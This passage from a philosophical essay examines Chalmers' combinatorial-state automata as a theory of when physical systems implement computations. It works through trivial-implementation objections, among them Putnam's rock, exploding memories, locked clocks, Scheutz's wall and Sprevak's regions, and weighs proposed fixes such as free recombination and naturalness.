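Here x is a physical state, F is what the physics does to it in one step, Π is the grouping of physical states into formal ones, and G is the formal rule. The equation means that we get the same result whether we let the physics run for a step and then read off the formal state, or read off the formal state first and then apply the rule. The equation doesn't require the system to have parts, so Chalmers' first clause adds that requirement.

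The third clause uses strong conditionals, as for FSAs, but now they cover every combination of substates. If a rule depends on only a few components, Chalmers says we can require a more restricted conditional, in which the corresponding regions must bring about the result by themselves.

These conditions don't specify which state the system is in, which presumably matters for experience. A circuit that implements the XOR automaton does so whether it is cycling or stuck in 00. If implementing some automaton is sufficient for having a mind, we would expect whether that mind is in pain or comfortable to depend on the automaton's state as well as its rules. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), which generalizes Chalmers' CSA, includes the state by defining a particular computation as an automaton together with an initial state and a number of steps. It requires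 the physical system to start in a state that maps to that initial state.

### Implementing the example

A board has two small circuits, left and right, each of which holds either a high voltage (1) or a low voltage (0). Once a second, the left circuit takes the value the right one had. At the same moment, the right circuit goes high if the two values were different and low if they were the same. If we start the board in 01 and run it for an hour, it goes through its three-state cycle 1,200 times and never reaches 00. But it implements the CSA only if both circuits would have stayed low if someone had set them both low.

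A clock and a dial easily implement the corresponding FSA. With the dial at 1, we map the successive states of the clock to A, B, C, A, B, C and so on. With the dial at 2, we map all of them to D.

The CSA needs two regions, and the dial can't be one of them, because a dial stays where it is and both components of the automaton change during the cycle. We might try two clocks instead, in separate places, and label their states like this:

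| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left clock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right clock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both clocks start at tick 1, they go through 01, 11, 10, 01 and so on, as the automaton requires. But if the right clock had been two ticks ahead, the left clock would be at tick 1 and the right clock at tick 3, which is the state 00. The automaton stays in 00, but the clocks would move to ticks 2 and 4, which is 11.

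No other labeling would fix this, because the rule makes the first component's next value depend on the second component, while the left clock's next state doesn't depend on the right clock. Requiring all four combinations to come out right reveals that the two clocks reproduce the sequence of states without interacting.

### Why the parts have to be separate

The clock and the dial failed as an implementation of the CSA only because we insisted on separate regions. If we drop that condition, we can define the substates as follows:

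| Substate | Definition |
|---|---|
| First component is 1 | B or C |
| First component is 0 | A or D |
| Second component is 1 | A or B |
| Second component is 0 | C or D |

Each letter stands for the group of clock-and-dial states we mapped to it. When the system is in A, its first component counts as 0 and its second as 1. The next tick takes it to B, where both count as 1, as the rules require. The other three cases also follow the rules, so every strong conditional holds. But nothing in the system corresponds to one component affecting another, because the "first component" is only an indirect description of the clock and dial as a whole.

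Chalmers proves that, without an independence condition, any system that implements the FSA corresponding to a CSA also implements the CSA. For each value of each component, he defines the physical substate as the set of all physical states that map to an FSA state in which the component has that value. The system then satisfies every conditional for the CSA. Without an independence condition, a rock that contains a clock and a dial would therefore implement every finite CSA without inputs, including one for a human brain.

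Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, makes the same point with arithmetic, turning the vector into a single number by using its entries as powers of successive primes. In the XOR example, 01 becomes 2^0 × 3^1 = 3, 11 becomes 6, 10 becomes 2 and 00 becomes 1. The automaton goes from 3 to 6 to 2 and back to 3, while 1 stays at 1. Every whole number has only one factorization into primes, so we can always recover the vector. Sprevak concludes that CSAs and FSAs look like two notations for the same thing, and that the independence condition does most to block triviality. This seems right, since writing a state as a list doesn't constrain a physical object until we require the entries to correspond to different parts of it.

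It is harder to say what makes parts independent. Being able to change either of two components without changing the other is not enough. In the collapsed example, moving the clock from a state in A to a state in B changes the "first component" from 0 to 1 and leaves the "second component" at 1. All four combinations are possible, so the fake components vary as freely as real ones. Chalmers' requirement that components occupy distinct regions excludes them, because no limited part of the system determines the value of either one.

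But requiring distinct regions also excludes some real computers. Sprevak gives the example of a system that stores different components as vibrations of different frequencies in the same place. Another is the mercury delay line, a form of memory in early computers, which stored data as pulses traveling through the same tube of mercury, distinguished by their timing. Chalmers himself mentions virtual memory, in which a stored value can move around the machine. He offers his conditions as sufficient for implementation and leaves open how far we could loosen them without letting in the wrong systems.

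Sprevak points out that we can't fill this gap by counting parts as independent whenever we treat them that way, because then what a system computes would depend on us. He thinks the condition should instead constrain what the physical features represent. This would help a theory of experience only if we could explain representation without already assuming a mind.

### How the demands grow

An automaton with n components that can each take k values has k^n total states, and an implementation must make the correct transition from every one of them. The XOR automaton has 4 total states. An automaton with ten two-valued components has 1,024, and one with a hundred has more than 10^30. Chalmers considers a CSA with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. Its transitions must satisfy 10^1000 conditions, each of which specifies one of 10^1000 possible results. He estimates that an arbitrary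 set of states has less than a one in (10^1000)^(10^1000) chance of satisfying them all.

This calculation can't settle the matter, because Putnam chose the mapping *after* seeing what the rock does, and we also need to know how much this freedom helps. Suppose we pick two regions of a rock, each with 100 distinguishable states. We can label each region's states as we like, which gives us 200 choices. But the two regions can be in 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint states, and every one of them has to lead to a joint state with the right labels. For three regions, we have 300 choices and a million joint states. Each new region adds only 100 choices but multiplies the number of joint states by 100. With a single region, as in an FSA, there are exactly as many labels to choose as transitions to get right, which helps explain why Putnam could do so much by grouping states.

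The physics of the rock also makes this difficult. Suppose the automaton has one component for each neuron in a brain, and one component's rule is to fire if enough of the several thousand components connected to it have just fired. The corresponding region of the rock must then respond in the right way to several thousand other particular regions, some of them far away. But heat and vibration in a rock mostly pass between neighboring regions. If we had put a distant region into a different state, the effect would have arrived late and mixed with everything else, if it was noticeable at all.

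This doesn't prove that no rock implements the automaton. Chalmers says such a proof is impossible while we don't know the fundamental constituents of matter, because every proton might have an infinitely rich internal structure. He thinks anyone who believes rocks implement every computation would need a remarkably strong argument. The labeling argument also assumes that the parts of the rock affect one another in no special pattern, so it doesn't apply to a system designed to pass the test.

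Small automata are much easier to implement. Chalmers accepts that every system implements a one-state CSA and that most implement a two-state CSA. An ordinary rock might well implement the XOR automaton under some choice of regions. He doesn't regard this as a problem.

### Minds without inputs or outputs

Chalmers wanted a CSA to be hard to implement even if it has no inputs or outputs, partly because a person who is blind, deaf and paralyzed can still have a mind. His first answer to this case was to draw the automaton's boundary further in. The CSA allows a second answer, that the person's mind depends on an automaton with no inputs at all. In the XOR example, each component acts as an input to the other, so the system must meet conditions on how its components change state even though nothing reaches it from outside. The paralyzed person's brain has an enormous number of such dependencies,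 of the form "if this neuron were in a different state, then...".

The second answer seems better for phenomenal states. Someone with a headache in a dark, quiet room is receiving very little input. It is more natural to look for the computational basis of the headache in how the parts of their brain are affecting one another. It would be odd if that basis depended mainly on how their brain would respond if somebody switched on the light.

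This answer works only if CSAs without inputs are hard to implement. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite ones have trivial implementations very similar to those CSAs were supposed to avoid. If that is right, Chalmers would have to fall back on his first answer.

### Can a CSA describe every computation?

Because we can redescribe a Turing machine as a CSA, Chalmers says a system implements the Turing machine whenever it implements the corresponding CSA. He says the same of cellular automata and programs in languages such as Pascal. The translation sometimes involves arbitrary choices, such as whether writing a symbol and moving the head count as one step or two, but he thinks little depends on them.

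Sprevak objects that translating a Turing machine into a CSA loses some of the machine's method. He calls machines weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same method. He accepts that a Turing machine has a weakly equivalent CSA. But a Turing machine keeps its data on the tape and its control states in the head, while in the CSA, head and tape are entries in one long vector, so nothing requires them to be different kinds of physical part. Also, a Turing machine on square 1 has to pass over every square in between to read square 15,000, while a component of a CSA can depend directly on any other component.

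We could repair the translation by marking some components as data and others as control, and by adding rules that make the CSA step through the squares in order. Sprevak replies that the second repair puts the restriction in the wrong place, because moving one square at a time is part of a Turing machine's architecture, whereas in the CSA it would be another rule in its table. He also thinks each repair that makes the CSA more like a Turing machine makes it less like something else, such as a quantum computer or MOSAIC, a model of motor control in which quantities change continuously.

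Sprevak allows that a physical system running MOSAIC could also implement a CSA. But he compares the two descriptions to a quantum-mechanical and a molecular description of the same cat, which can both be true without having the same content.

This is a strong objection to the claim that CSAs provide the implementation conditions for every kind of computation, but a weaker one to the claim that implementing some CSA is sufficient for pain. If two systems have the same dependencies among the same number of parts, it is hard to see why classifying a dependency as architecture rather than program should make a difference to pain. A defender of sufficiency only needs CSAs to capture the organization that experience depends on, which may not include every distinction that matters in computer science.

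Brown argues that a CSA is not a computational model in the usual sense, partly because it is too powerful. The rule for a component can be any function of the whole state. Suppose 40 components hold the digits of two 20-digit numbers, and another 40 each follow the rule "become the digit that belongs in this place of the product". The CSA then multiplies the two numbers in a single step. Nobody could learn how to multiply from those rules, which illustrates Brown's complaint that CSAs do not show algorithms clearly. He adds that, without further restrictions, they can "compute" uncomputable things. For example, the rules of a CSA with infinitely many components could specify which computer programs eventually stop, and Turing proved that no Turing machine can work this out in general.

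Chalmers had already said that infinite CSAs need restrictions, so that their vectors and rules don't encode an infinite amount of information, but he didn't give the details. Finite CSAs don't have this problem, since a large enough table can list any finite set of answers. One-step multiplication is a problem if we want to use CSAs to explain what an algorithm is, but it seems less serious if we only want to describe physical systems. A circuit that produced all 40 digits in one step would implement the one-step CSA, and a circuit that did long multiplication would implement a different CSA with many steps. Brown finds it unclear which of these two uses Chalmers intended for CSAs. Brown also complained in an earlier version of the argument, *Implementation and Indeterminacy* (2004), that CSAs are too loosely related to their physical implementations.

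### Abstract state machines and timing

Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, agrees with Chalmers that implementation is a matter of causal structure, but thinks CSAs leave out too much of it. He imagines a Turing machine built of steel and rubber that changes T to F and F to T on a paper tape. Its head is so worn that it tears the paper. The corresponding CSA has no component for wear, so we can't use it to predict the tear. Miłkowski cares about breakdowns because scientists learn a great deal about how the brain works from the effects of injuries.

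He has a similar concern about time. Psychologists often test theories of mental processes by measuring how long people take to respond, as in mental rotation experiments. But the steps of a CSA have no duration, so the XOR automaton is the same whether each step takes a microsecond or a century.

Miłkowski also objects that CSAs cover only digital computation. According to Miłkowski, Chalmers answers that we can simulate an analog system digitally as precisely as we like, and that noise limits the analog system's precision anyway. Miłkowski replies that the simulation still has a different causal structure from the original. If we count only the digital version as computation, analog computers don't compute. One way to avoid this is to generalize the CSA, as *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* does with an automaton whose structured variables can be analog or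 digital.

If Chalmers wants one formalism for all computation, Miłkowski argues, he should replace CSAs with abstract state machines, which the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich developed for describing algorithms of any kind. The state of such a machine can be any mathematical structure, and we can describe the same algorithm in outline or fill in more and more detail. Three axioms define an algorithm in this framework:

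- it determines a sequence of states for each valid input,
- its states are structures, and
- a fixed, finite description determines how each state leads to the next.

A fourth axiom allows only undeniably computable operations at the start. This excludes automata that have uncomputable answers built in, so it is the sort of restriction Brown found missing.

Chalmers turned to abstract state machines in his 2012 reply to the symposium. They deal with much of the complaint about generality, but they still need an independence condition. If we could define the physical counterpart of each part of the structure by an arbitrary grouping of global states, the collapse argument would apply to them as it did to CSAs.

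Miłkowski doesn't think abstract state machines are enough either, because they also leave out how long each step takes in a physical machine. He wants a theory of implementation to include a specification that an engineer could use to build the computer. That is reasonable if we want to explain someone's reaction times, but it is less clear whether experience depends on such details. If implementing a CSA is sufficient for pain, then a system that runs it a million times more slowly than a brain is also in pain. Someone who finds this incredible will also want the theory to include timing.

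### Do cognitive scientists use CSAs?

Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, grants for the sake of argument that Chalmers has found sufficient conditions for non-trivial implementation. Her objection is that cognitive scientists don't describe minds in this way. Their models usually say which mathematical function a system computes:

- David Marr's theory of early vision explains how we detect edges by a function that smooths the image on the retina and picks out sharp changes in brightness.
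- Shimon Ullman's model recovers the shape of a moving object from three views of four points that don't lie in one plane.
- Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise explain reaching for an object by subtracting the position of the hand from the position of the target.
- Randy Gallistel explains how a Tunisian desert ant finds its way home by the computation of a vector from its current position to the nest.

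None of these models is a CSA, and Egan argues that redescribing Ullman's as one would add structure that isn't there. She also notes that a brain may need very complicated machinery to compute a simple function. Chalmers' short definition of implementation requires the causal structure of the machinery to mirror the formal structure of the computation, and in that case it doesn't.

Egan's examples are a good reason to doubt that CSAs are the foundation of cognitive science as practiced. But a theory of experience needs detail that these models leave out. Two systems could compute the ant's vector by completely different internal processes, and a model that mentions only the function would be true of both. If only the function mattered to experience, we would be back near behaviorism, which Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. Egan doesn't deny that the finer structure exists, and she is sure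 Chalmers is right that the human mind is, as a matter of empirical fact, a very complex CSA.

But her examples show that anyone who thinks a CSA is sufficient for pain can't simply take the automaton from an existing theory in cognitive science. They would have to decide for themselves whether its components should be brain areas, neurons or something smaller.

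## Which false implementations still pass the test?

Chalmers' conditions for implementing a CSA exclude Putnam's rock and the single clock and dial. But some systems satisfy the conditions even though they intuitively lack the right structure. Chalmers found the first such system himself, in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996).

### A memory that triples at every step

Chalmers began with the input memory, the roll of paper that seemed to let a zero-printing machine pass for a prime-tester. Giving each component of a CSA its own roll doesn't implement the CSA, because each roll changes without regard to the others, while the automaton's rule for a component almost certainly depends on the other components. Suppose there are three components, and their rolls read *a*, *b* and *c* when the input I arrives. They next read *a*I, *b*I and *c*I, and the first would read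 *a*I whatever was on the other two. Two unconnected clocks failed to implement the XOR automaton for the same reason.

So each roll has to record what was on all of them. In Chalmers' construction, the state [*a*, *b*, *c*] with input I leads to [*abc*I, *abc*I, *abc*I], where *abc*I is the old contents of the three rolls in order, followed by the input.

The XOR automaton has two components and no inputs, so a version for it needs two rolls. At each step, a mechanism replaces what is on each roll with the old contents of the first roll followed by the old contents of the second:

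| Step | First roll | Second roll | Formal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 2 | 0101 | 0101 | 10 |
| 3 | 01010101 | 01010101 | 01 |

We choose the labels afterwards to fit the automaton's rules. For example, the string 0101 counts as 1 on the first roll and as 0 on the second.

Suppose that at step 1 someone swaps the second roll for one that reads 00, which counts as 0. The formal state is then 10, and 01 should follow. Both rolls will next read 0100. Only this pair of rolls could have produced that string, so we haven't used it for anything else, and we can count it as 0 on the first roll and 1 on the second. With a mark between the two halves, this works even for rolls of different lengths. We can handle every other swap the same way, so all the strong conditionals hold. The rolls are also in distinct regions, as the independence condition requires.

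With two components, each component's string doubles in length at every step. With three, each string triples, so after 100 steps it is 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times its original length. If each string began as a single symbol, after 168 steps it would have more symbols than the observable universe has atoms.

### Why the memory has to grow

Chalmers argues that any construction in Putnam's style will explode like this. Such constructions are blind, in the sense that the physical system's behavior doesn't depend on the automaton, and all the fitting is done afterward by choosing labels. In a blind system, two different situations must never lead to the same physical state of a component, because the automaton's rules might require different values in the two cases, and a physical state can have only one label.

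Suppose there are three components with two possible values each, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint states. To distinguish these states, each component needs eight possible values at the next step. Three components with eight values each have 512 joint states, so each component needs 512 values at the step after that, and then about 134 million. That is 1, 3, 9 and then 27 two-way switches per component. In general, if there are n components with k values each, each component needs k^n values at the next step and k^(n²) at the one after. The space needed to store one of k^m values is proportional to m, so the system gets n times bigger at every step.

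A two-circuit board that genuinely implements the XOR automaton doesn't grow, because it discards information. Its right-hand circuit goes low after both 00 and 11, so that circuit's state doesn't show which came before. This loss is harmless because the automaton's rule for that component treats the two cases alike. But someone had to wire the board to merge the cases that the rule merges. A blind system has no such wiring, so it has to keep all the information.

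The argument assumes that a region of fixed size can hold only a limited number of distinguishable states. This isn't strictly true in classical physics, where the exact position of a single particle could encode a string of any length. But if three components start with one decimal digit each, each string has 81 digits after four steps. Storing 81 digits as a position in a one-meter box would require distinguishing places 10^-81 meters apart, and an atomic nucleus is about 10^-15 meters across. The slightest disturbance would erase the later digits, so the strong conditionals would fail.

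If an automaton had one component for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, each string would contain more symbols after eight steps than there are atoms in the universe. Limiting each region's record to the regions for, say, 5,000 connected neurons would only delay this until step 22.

Chalmers therefore thinks that any physically possible system that implements a complex CSA does so because its parts interact in the right way. The merely possible systems still bother him, and on reflection he thinks a better definition would exclude them. One could instead accept them as implementations, on the grounds that so much happens in a system of that size that it contains every computation, as Borges' Library of Babel contains every possible book.

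### Clocks that can't get out of step

The strings in the table are very repetitive. For example, 01010101 records only the starting state, 01, and that three steps have passed. A dial set to 01 and a clock at 3 would store the same information. The rest of the paper in the rolls is useful only if somebody swaps them. If nobody can, a dial and a clock would be enough for each region.

Brown's trivial implementation of a finite CSA without inputs works in much the same way. As Chalmers describes it in his 2012 reply to the symposium, each region has its own clock and dial, and the regions are synchronized.

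The XOR automaton's total states are again labeled A (01), B (11), C (10) and D (00). Each of two regions contains a clock and a dial that together implement the corresponding FSA. We read the first component off region one and the second off region two. Since A stands for 01, the first component is 0 if region one is in A, and the second is 1 if region two is in A.

| Region one | Region two | Formal state | Should become | Becomes |
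|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| B | B | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| C | C | 10 | 01 | 01 |
| D | D | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| B | C | 10 | 01 | 11 |

The system makes the correct transition when the regions match, but in the last row they don't. Region one goes from B to C, which makes the first component 1, and region two goes from C to A, which makes the second component 1. Of the 16 possible pairs of letters, only the four matched pairs lead to the correct transition.

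So far we have only the two clocks that already failed, with dials added, but this time we can lock the regions together. If a single steel shaft turns both clocks, as in a tower clock with several faces, and a rod joins the dials, then region one can never be at B while region two is at C.

The locked system satisfies Chalmers' definition as written. The definition requires certain things to happen *if* the system is in a given combination of substates. It doesn't require every combination of physical substates to be possible, and a combination that can't occur can't produce a wrong transition. Each of the four formal states still has matched physical states assigned to it, and the strong conditionals hold for all of those physical states. The components are in distinct regions, and we can find the second component's value by looking only at region two. Yet the shaft drives both clocks,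 and neither clock drives the other.

This construction needs far fewer parts than the exploding memory. For a CSA with n two-valued components, each region needs a clock and a dial made of n two-way switches, which is enough to record any starting state. With 86 billion components, there would be 86 billion dials of 86 billion switches each, or about 7 × 10^21 switches, which is fewer than the number of atoms in a one-kilogram rock. Chalmers' reassurance that false implementations are physically impossible therefore doesn't apply to locked clocks.

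Brown's suggestion concerns automata without inputs, but it seems to extend to those with inputs. We could replace each region's clock with a roll of paper, send every input to all the rolls, and lock them together so that they always carry the same record. Each roll would grow by only one entry per step. The system would still have to produce the right outputs.

### Recombining the parts

Chalmers has two replies to the locked clocks. One requires that the parts be freely recombinable, so that any state of region one can occur with any state of region two. The locked clocks fail this requirement. Unlocking them makes the other twelve combinations possible, but the system makes the wrong transition from each of them.

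Chalmers seems to have intended free recombination from the start. In 1996 he attributed the strength of his account to the requirement that the parts of a state be "independently variable". But his definition required only distinct regions, which is a weaker condition. By adding free recombination, he in effect concedes that distinct regions were not enough.

The requirement may also exclude some genuine computers, depending on how we describe their components. The interlocking levers in a railway signal box prevent a signaller from clearing two conflicting routes at once. If we describe two such levers as two components with two values each, one of the four combinations is impossible, and the signal box fails the requirement. But if we describe the pair as a single component with three values, this lock no longer makes the signal box fail. A brain seems to meet the requirement fairly well,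 because an electrode can make one neuron fire without first changing the states of the others.

The other reply is that the mismatched combinations were possible all along, because locks can break. If the shaft snapped, region one could be at B while region two was at C, and the system would go to 11 instead of the required 01.

Real computers can break too. If a wire in a laptop came loose, the laptop would stop following its program, but we wouldn't conclude that it hadn't been running the program before. Chalmers allows that strong conditionals might hold only in most circumstances, excluding extraordinary ones. If an intact wire is a normal background condition for the laptop, then an intact shaft should be one for the clocks.

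This answer works when the lock is broken at the time, but a mismatch can also arise with the lock intact. Suppose a repairer takes the tower clock apart, sets one face an hour ahead and reassembles it. The shaft is intact and the mechanism runs normally, but from then on the faces disagree. Similarly, we could uncouple the two regions, set them to B and C, and couple them again. The system would then be in state 10 under normal background conditions, and it would go to 11. A strong conditional applies however the system got into its state, so it doesn't matter that the regions had to be uncoupled first. The laptop is different because its wire is still loose when the transition goes wrong.

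A more elaborate lock might correct mismatches as they arose, for example by making region one follow region two. If region one were at B and region two at C, both would go to A, which gives 01, as the automaton requires. But if region one were at A and region two at B, the formal state would be 01, which should become 11. Both regions would go to C, which gives 10. To get all such cases right, the lock would have to respond to the first component of region one and the second component of region two just as the automaton's rules specify. It would then be hard to deny that the system implements the automaton.

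That leaves locks that no repairer could undo, because a law of nature forbids the mismatched states. It is difficult to think of a realistic example with clocks and dials. Still, free recombination is the more reliable reply, because it excludes such locks and the point about breakage does not.

Requiring that one part really affect another would exclude the locked clocks, but it may not replace free recombination. In the XOR automaton, the first component takes the old value of the second, so region two should cause region one's next state. In the locked clocks it doesn't, because the shaft moves both. Chalmers' more restricted conditional, on which the relevant parts must cause the result by themselves, is a step toward such a requirement. But the usual way to find out whether region two affects region one is to change region two and leave region one alone, which the lock prevents. So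 it isn't clear that we could apply the requirement without also considering the mismatched combinations.

### A wall that receives inputs

In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz drops Putnam's restriction on how we may label inputs and argues that every ordinary open system is a model of every FSA, including FSAs with inputs.

Scheutz was criticizing Jack Copeland, who had worked out the proof behind Searle's claim that a wall runs WordStar and then tried to block it. The proof pairs states of the wall with a record of a real computer running the program. Copeland objected that all the computing had happened outside the wall. He proposed that an honest labeling must not depend on a record made after the event and must get the counterfactuals right. Scheutz replied that even a wall can meet both conditions.

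Scheutz treats the object's boundary as the place where inputs arrive and its interior as what carries the automaton's states. By Putnam's principle, the boundary is never in the same state twice. He divides time into an endless series of intervals and assigns the automaton's starting state to the interior during the first one. He then gives each later interior state the label that the automaton's rules require, given the preceding labels of the interior and the boundary.

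Here is how this might go for the automaton that tracks whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s:

| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interior | Even | Odd | Odd | Even | Even |

The automaton has four transitions, one for each pair of state and input. The boundary never repeats a state, so we can choose labels for its states that make all four transitions occur in the first four intervals.

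The wall does better than Putnam's rock in one respect. If a cloud had covered the sun, the light at the wall's boundary would have been different, and we could say that the wall had received a different input. Chalmers' complaint about Putnam's omniscient being also doesn't apply, because the input is now whatever happens at the boundary.

The labelling may fail for inputs that did not arrive. In interval 2 the interior was Odd and the boundary was 0, so the interior stayed Odd. If the boundary had instead been in its interval 3 condition, which counts as a 1, the interior should have gone to Even, but we have no reason to think it would have gone into any state with that label. Chalmers made the same objection to Putnam's own argument about inputs.

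One could try to avoid the objection by making the time part of each state. The boundary's condition during interval 3 would then be a state that can exist only during interval 3. Like Brown's lock, such states would make the awkward combinations impossible. They would also remove most of the content of a strong conditional, because "whenever the wall is in this state" would cover only one interval. States with built-in times fail if we require that any interior state be able to occur with any input.

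Scheutz is wary of using counterfactuals to settle the matter, because he thinks a theory of implementation should not include disputes about their nature and legitimacy. He concludes that we still lack an adequate notion of implementation, not that Searle was right, and he is optimistic about computational theories of mind. In *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, Scheutz (1999) argues that accounts that match physical states to computational states cannot overcome Putnam's theorem. He proposes replacing implementation with the realization of a function, a notion he develops from physical theories. Searle's wall alone doesn't show that we need this replacement, since its labels are sure to fit only the inputs it actually received.

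### Regions with shared borders

Sprevak argues that distinct regions are not sufficient to make components independent. He takes n regions of an object that share borders, perhaps through a connecting region. Each is an open system, so by Putnam's theorem each implements any FSA. He then treats what happens at the borders as inputs and outputs passing between the regions.

The inputs and outputs here are what Sprevak calls weak, meaning that any structure-preserving labeling will do. Strong inputs and outputs must also be of a certain physical type, such as keystrokes for a word processor. Even a thin border is a physical system that never repeats a state, so we can label it by Putnam's method too. The object then contains n automata whose transitions, under our labels, depend on one another in the way the CSA requires. Sprevak concludes that the object as a whole implements the CSA.

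We can label two neighboring regions of a rock, and the border between them, so that the rock's actual run matches the XOR automaton's run from 01 to 11, then 10, and so on. But if region one had started at 1, the starting state would have been 11, and the second component should have become 0 instead of 1. Something at the border would presumably have been different, but nothing in the labeling ensures that this would have put region two into a state that counts as 0.

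Sprevak's argument has the same gap that Chalmers found in Putnam's argument about inputs. The theorem Sprevak applies to each region is about automata without inputs. Weak inputs remove Putnam's restriction on labeling, but they don't guarantee how a region would respond to inputs it never received.

The hardest part of the argument seems to be giving the transitions modal force, meaning that they would also hold in circumstances that didn't occur, though Sprevak says it is not hard to modify the result to do this. We could put a clock and a dial in each region, but a clock advances to its next state whatever happens at the border. We could put an input memory in each region, but it would have to record what was in the neighboring regions, including their own growing records, so the problem of exploding memory would return. Or we could lock the regions together, as in Brown's construction.

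So Sprevak's argument doesn't seem to give a new kind of false implementation. He is still right that distinct regions are not sufficient for implementation, because the locked clocks occupy distinct regions and intuitively don't implement the automaton.

### Which ones survive?

If we follow the 1996 wording and ignore combinations of substates that can't occur, the exploding memory and the locked clocks both pass. So does a version of Scheutz's wall with times built into its states, if all the automaton's transitions occur during the run. Sprevak's regions don't pass as he describes them, because nothing makes their strong conditionals true. On this reading, even an automaton for a whole human brain could have a physically possible false implementation. An ordinary rock is probably not an example, since nothing in it keeps billions of clocks and dials in step.

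If the parts must also be freely recombinable, only the implementation with exponentially growing memory still passes the test. Someone could build one for a small automaton and a short run. With three components and ten steps, each string would reach 3^10 = 59,049 symbols, which would fit easily on a laptop. Whether this finite version passes depends on whether the conditionals may fail once the memory is full, a question that also arose for finite lookup tables. With 86 billion components and one step per millisecond, each string would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe within a hundredth of a second.

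## What further condition could exclude them?

A defender of computational sufficiency might see no need to exclude the growing memory, since no physical object could run a brain's automaton that way for more than a moment. Chalmers points out that whether this reply works depends on how strong the sufficiency thesis is. If the link between automata and minds is only a law of nature in our universe, a system that our laws forbid is no evidence against the thesis. But if the link holds as a matter of logic, the growing memory would have the mind that goes with the brain's automaton.

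Chalmers would rather exclude the growing memory, and there are several proposals for a condition that would do so. Sprevak says that any account of implementation should be clear, block the triviality arguments, and not explain implementation by anything mental, such as our beliefs or interests. The last requirement guards against circularity, since cognitive scientists hope to explain minds by computation.

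### Natural groupings of states

In 1996 Chalmers saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would exclude the trivial implementations. By his 2012 reply to the symposium, he had come to think some appeal to naturalness was inevitable.

The growing memory helps explain this change. Putnam's rock fails the strong conditionals, so Chalmers could reject it without deciding which groupings are natural. But the growing memory satisfies them, and the problem seems to be the grouping. On the first roll, 01 and 0101 count as 1 while 01010101 counts as 0, only because the automaton's rules require it. The independence condition has a similar weakness. If any scattered set of atoms can be a "region", we can choose regions almost as freely as Putnam chose states.

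The philosopher David Lewis suggested a way to make naturalness objective. On his account, a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of those few. Pruss (2019) raises a difficulty for such measures by comparing an electronic device that adds 8-bit numbers with a hydraulic one. Saying that a toggle switch is down is very complicated in the language of fundamental physics, and saying that a water valve is open is probably more complicated still. A limit on complexity high enough to admit the hydraulic adder may also admit gerrymandered inputs.

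We can't ban groupings of unlike states either. Sprevak notes that a rock's net thermal energy corresponds to a grouping of unconnected regions of its possible states, and that we often describe a computer's states by grouping signals in different components. A computer that encrypts its memory is a harder case for such a ban, because the physical patterns that store a 1 under one key may store a 0 under another. A definition of "stores a 1" therefore has to include the key and the decryption method. If a silicon brain were in pain, it is hard to believe that encrypting its memory would stop the pain.

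Naturalness in Lewis's sense is objective and isn't defined in terms of minds. But it comes in degrees, so a theory of experience would need either a cutoff, which looks arbitrary, or degrees of implementation. If implementation comes in degrees, it isn't clear what it would mean for a system to be in pain when it implements the relevant computation only to a low degree.

### Uniform mechanisms and causal relevance

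Chalmers suggested in 1996 that each formal transition might need a uniform causal mechanism behind it. He left the details open, and they matter because the growing memory meets this condition on one reading. At every step, its mechanism copies the contents of all the rolls onto each roll.

A better reading is that whatever makes a physical state count as a 1 must also bring about the next state. In the two-circuit board that implements the XOR automaton, any voltage in the high range has the same effect on the other circuit. The strings that count as 1 on a roll have no such shared effect, because the copying mechanism responds to their individual symbols. This reading excludes the growing memory, but it needs an account of when two effects are the same, and we could make any two effects count as the same by grouping them together. So it still seems to rely on naturalness.

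Uniformity could also exclude systems we want to keep. A computer with virtual memory may fetch a value from a chip at one moment and from a disk at the next. Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition for such computers, though he intends it to address the independence condition. First, the computer implements a complicated CSA that includes pointers to each value's location. Then we show mathematically how that CSA relates to the simpler one. The same method might help with uniformity. Brains are less orderly, since undamaged areas sometimes take over a function after a stroke. If the person feels the same pain as before, a theory of experience shouldn't imply otherwise because the mechanism has changed.

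Chalmers' other suggestion was to require causal relevance, which became the basis of his 2012 correction about the zero-printing machine. This requirement is less effective at excluding the growing memory, because the contents of each roll affect what appears on the others. A giant lookup table also meets the requirement.

For experience, the condition must also specify what the internal states should be relevant to. The pain of a patient who is paralyzed but awake during surgery has no effect on behavior. Requiring relevance to outputs would therefore exclude the states we most want the theory to cover, so relevance to later internal states should count too. The condition is then objective and uses no mental notions, but it is only as precise as our account of causation.

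### Real keyboards and real muscles

We could instead require inputs and outputs to be of particular physical kinds. Unlike the weaker requirement, which any structure-preserving labeling meets, this keeps a brick wall from counting as a word processor. But it doesn't constrain what happens between input and output, so it does not distinguish the prime-tester from a machine that only prints zeros.

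Shagrir has another worry about the strong requirement. A rock can't implement an automaton whose inputs and outputs require particular sensory and motor organs. But if those organs are what separate us from rocks, computation no longer makes the difference, which threatens computational sufficiency.

An isolated brain is a good test of the strong requirement. Suppose a brain's internal states fit automaton X under one grouping and automaton Y under another, and that X is sufficient for seeing a red ball and Y for seeing a blue one. While awake, the person says "red", which fits X but not Y, so a limit on outputs excludes Y. Then the person falls asleep and dreams about the ball. During vivid dreams, the brainstem blocks most commands to the muscles, so there is very little output to conflict with Y. If the limit on outputs were what excluded Y, falling asleep would add an experience of a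 blue ball to the experience of a red one.

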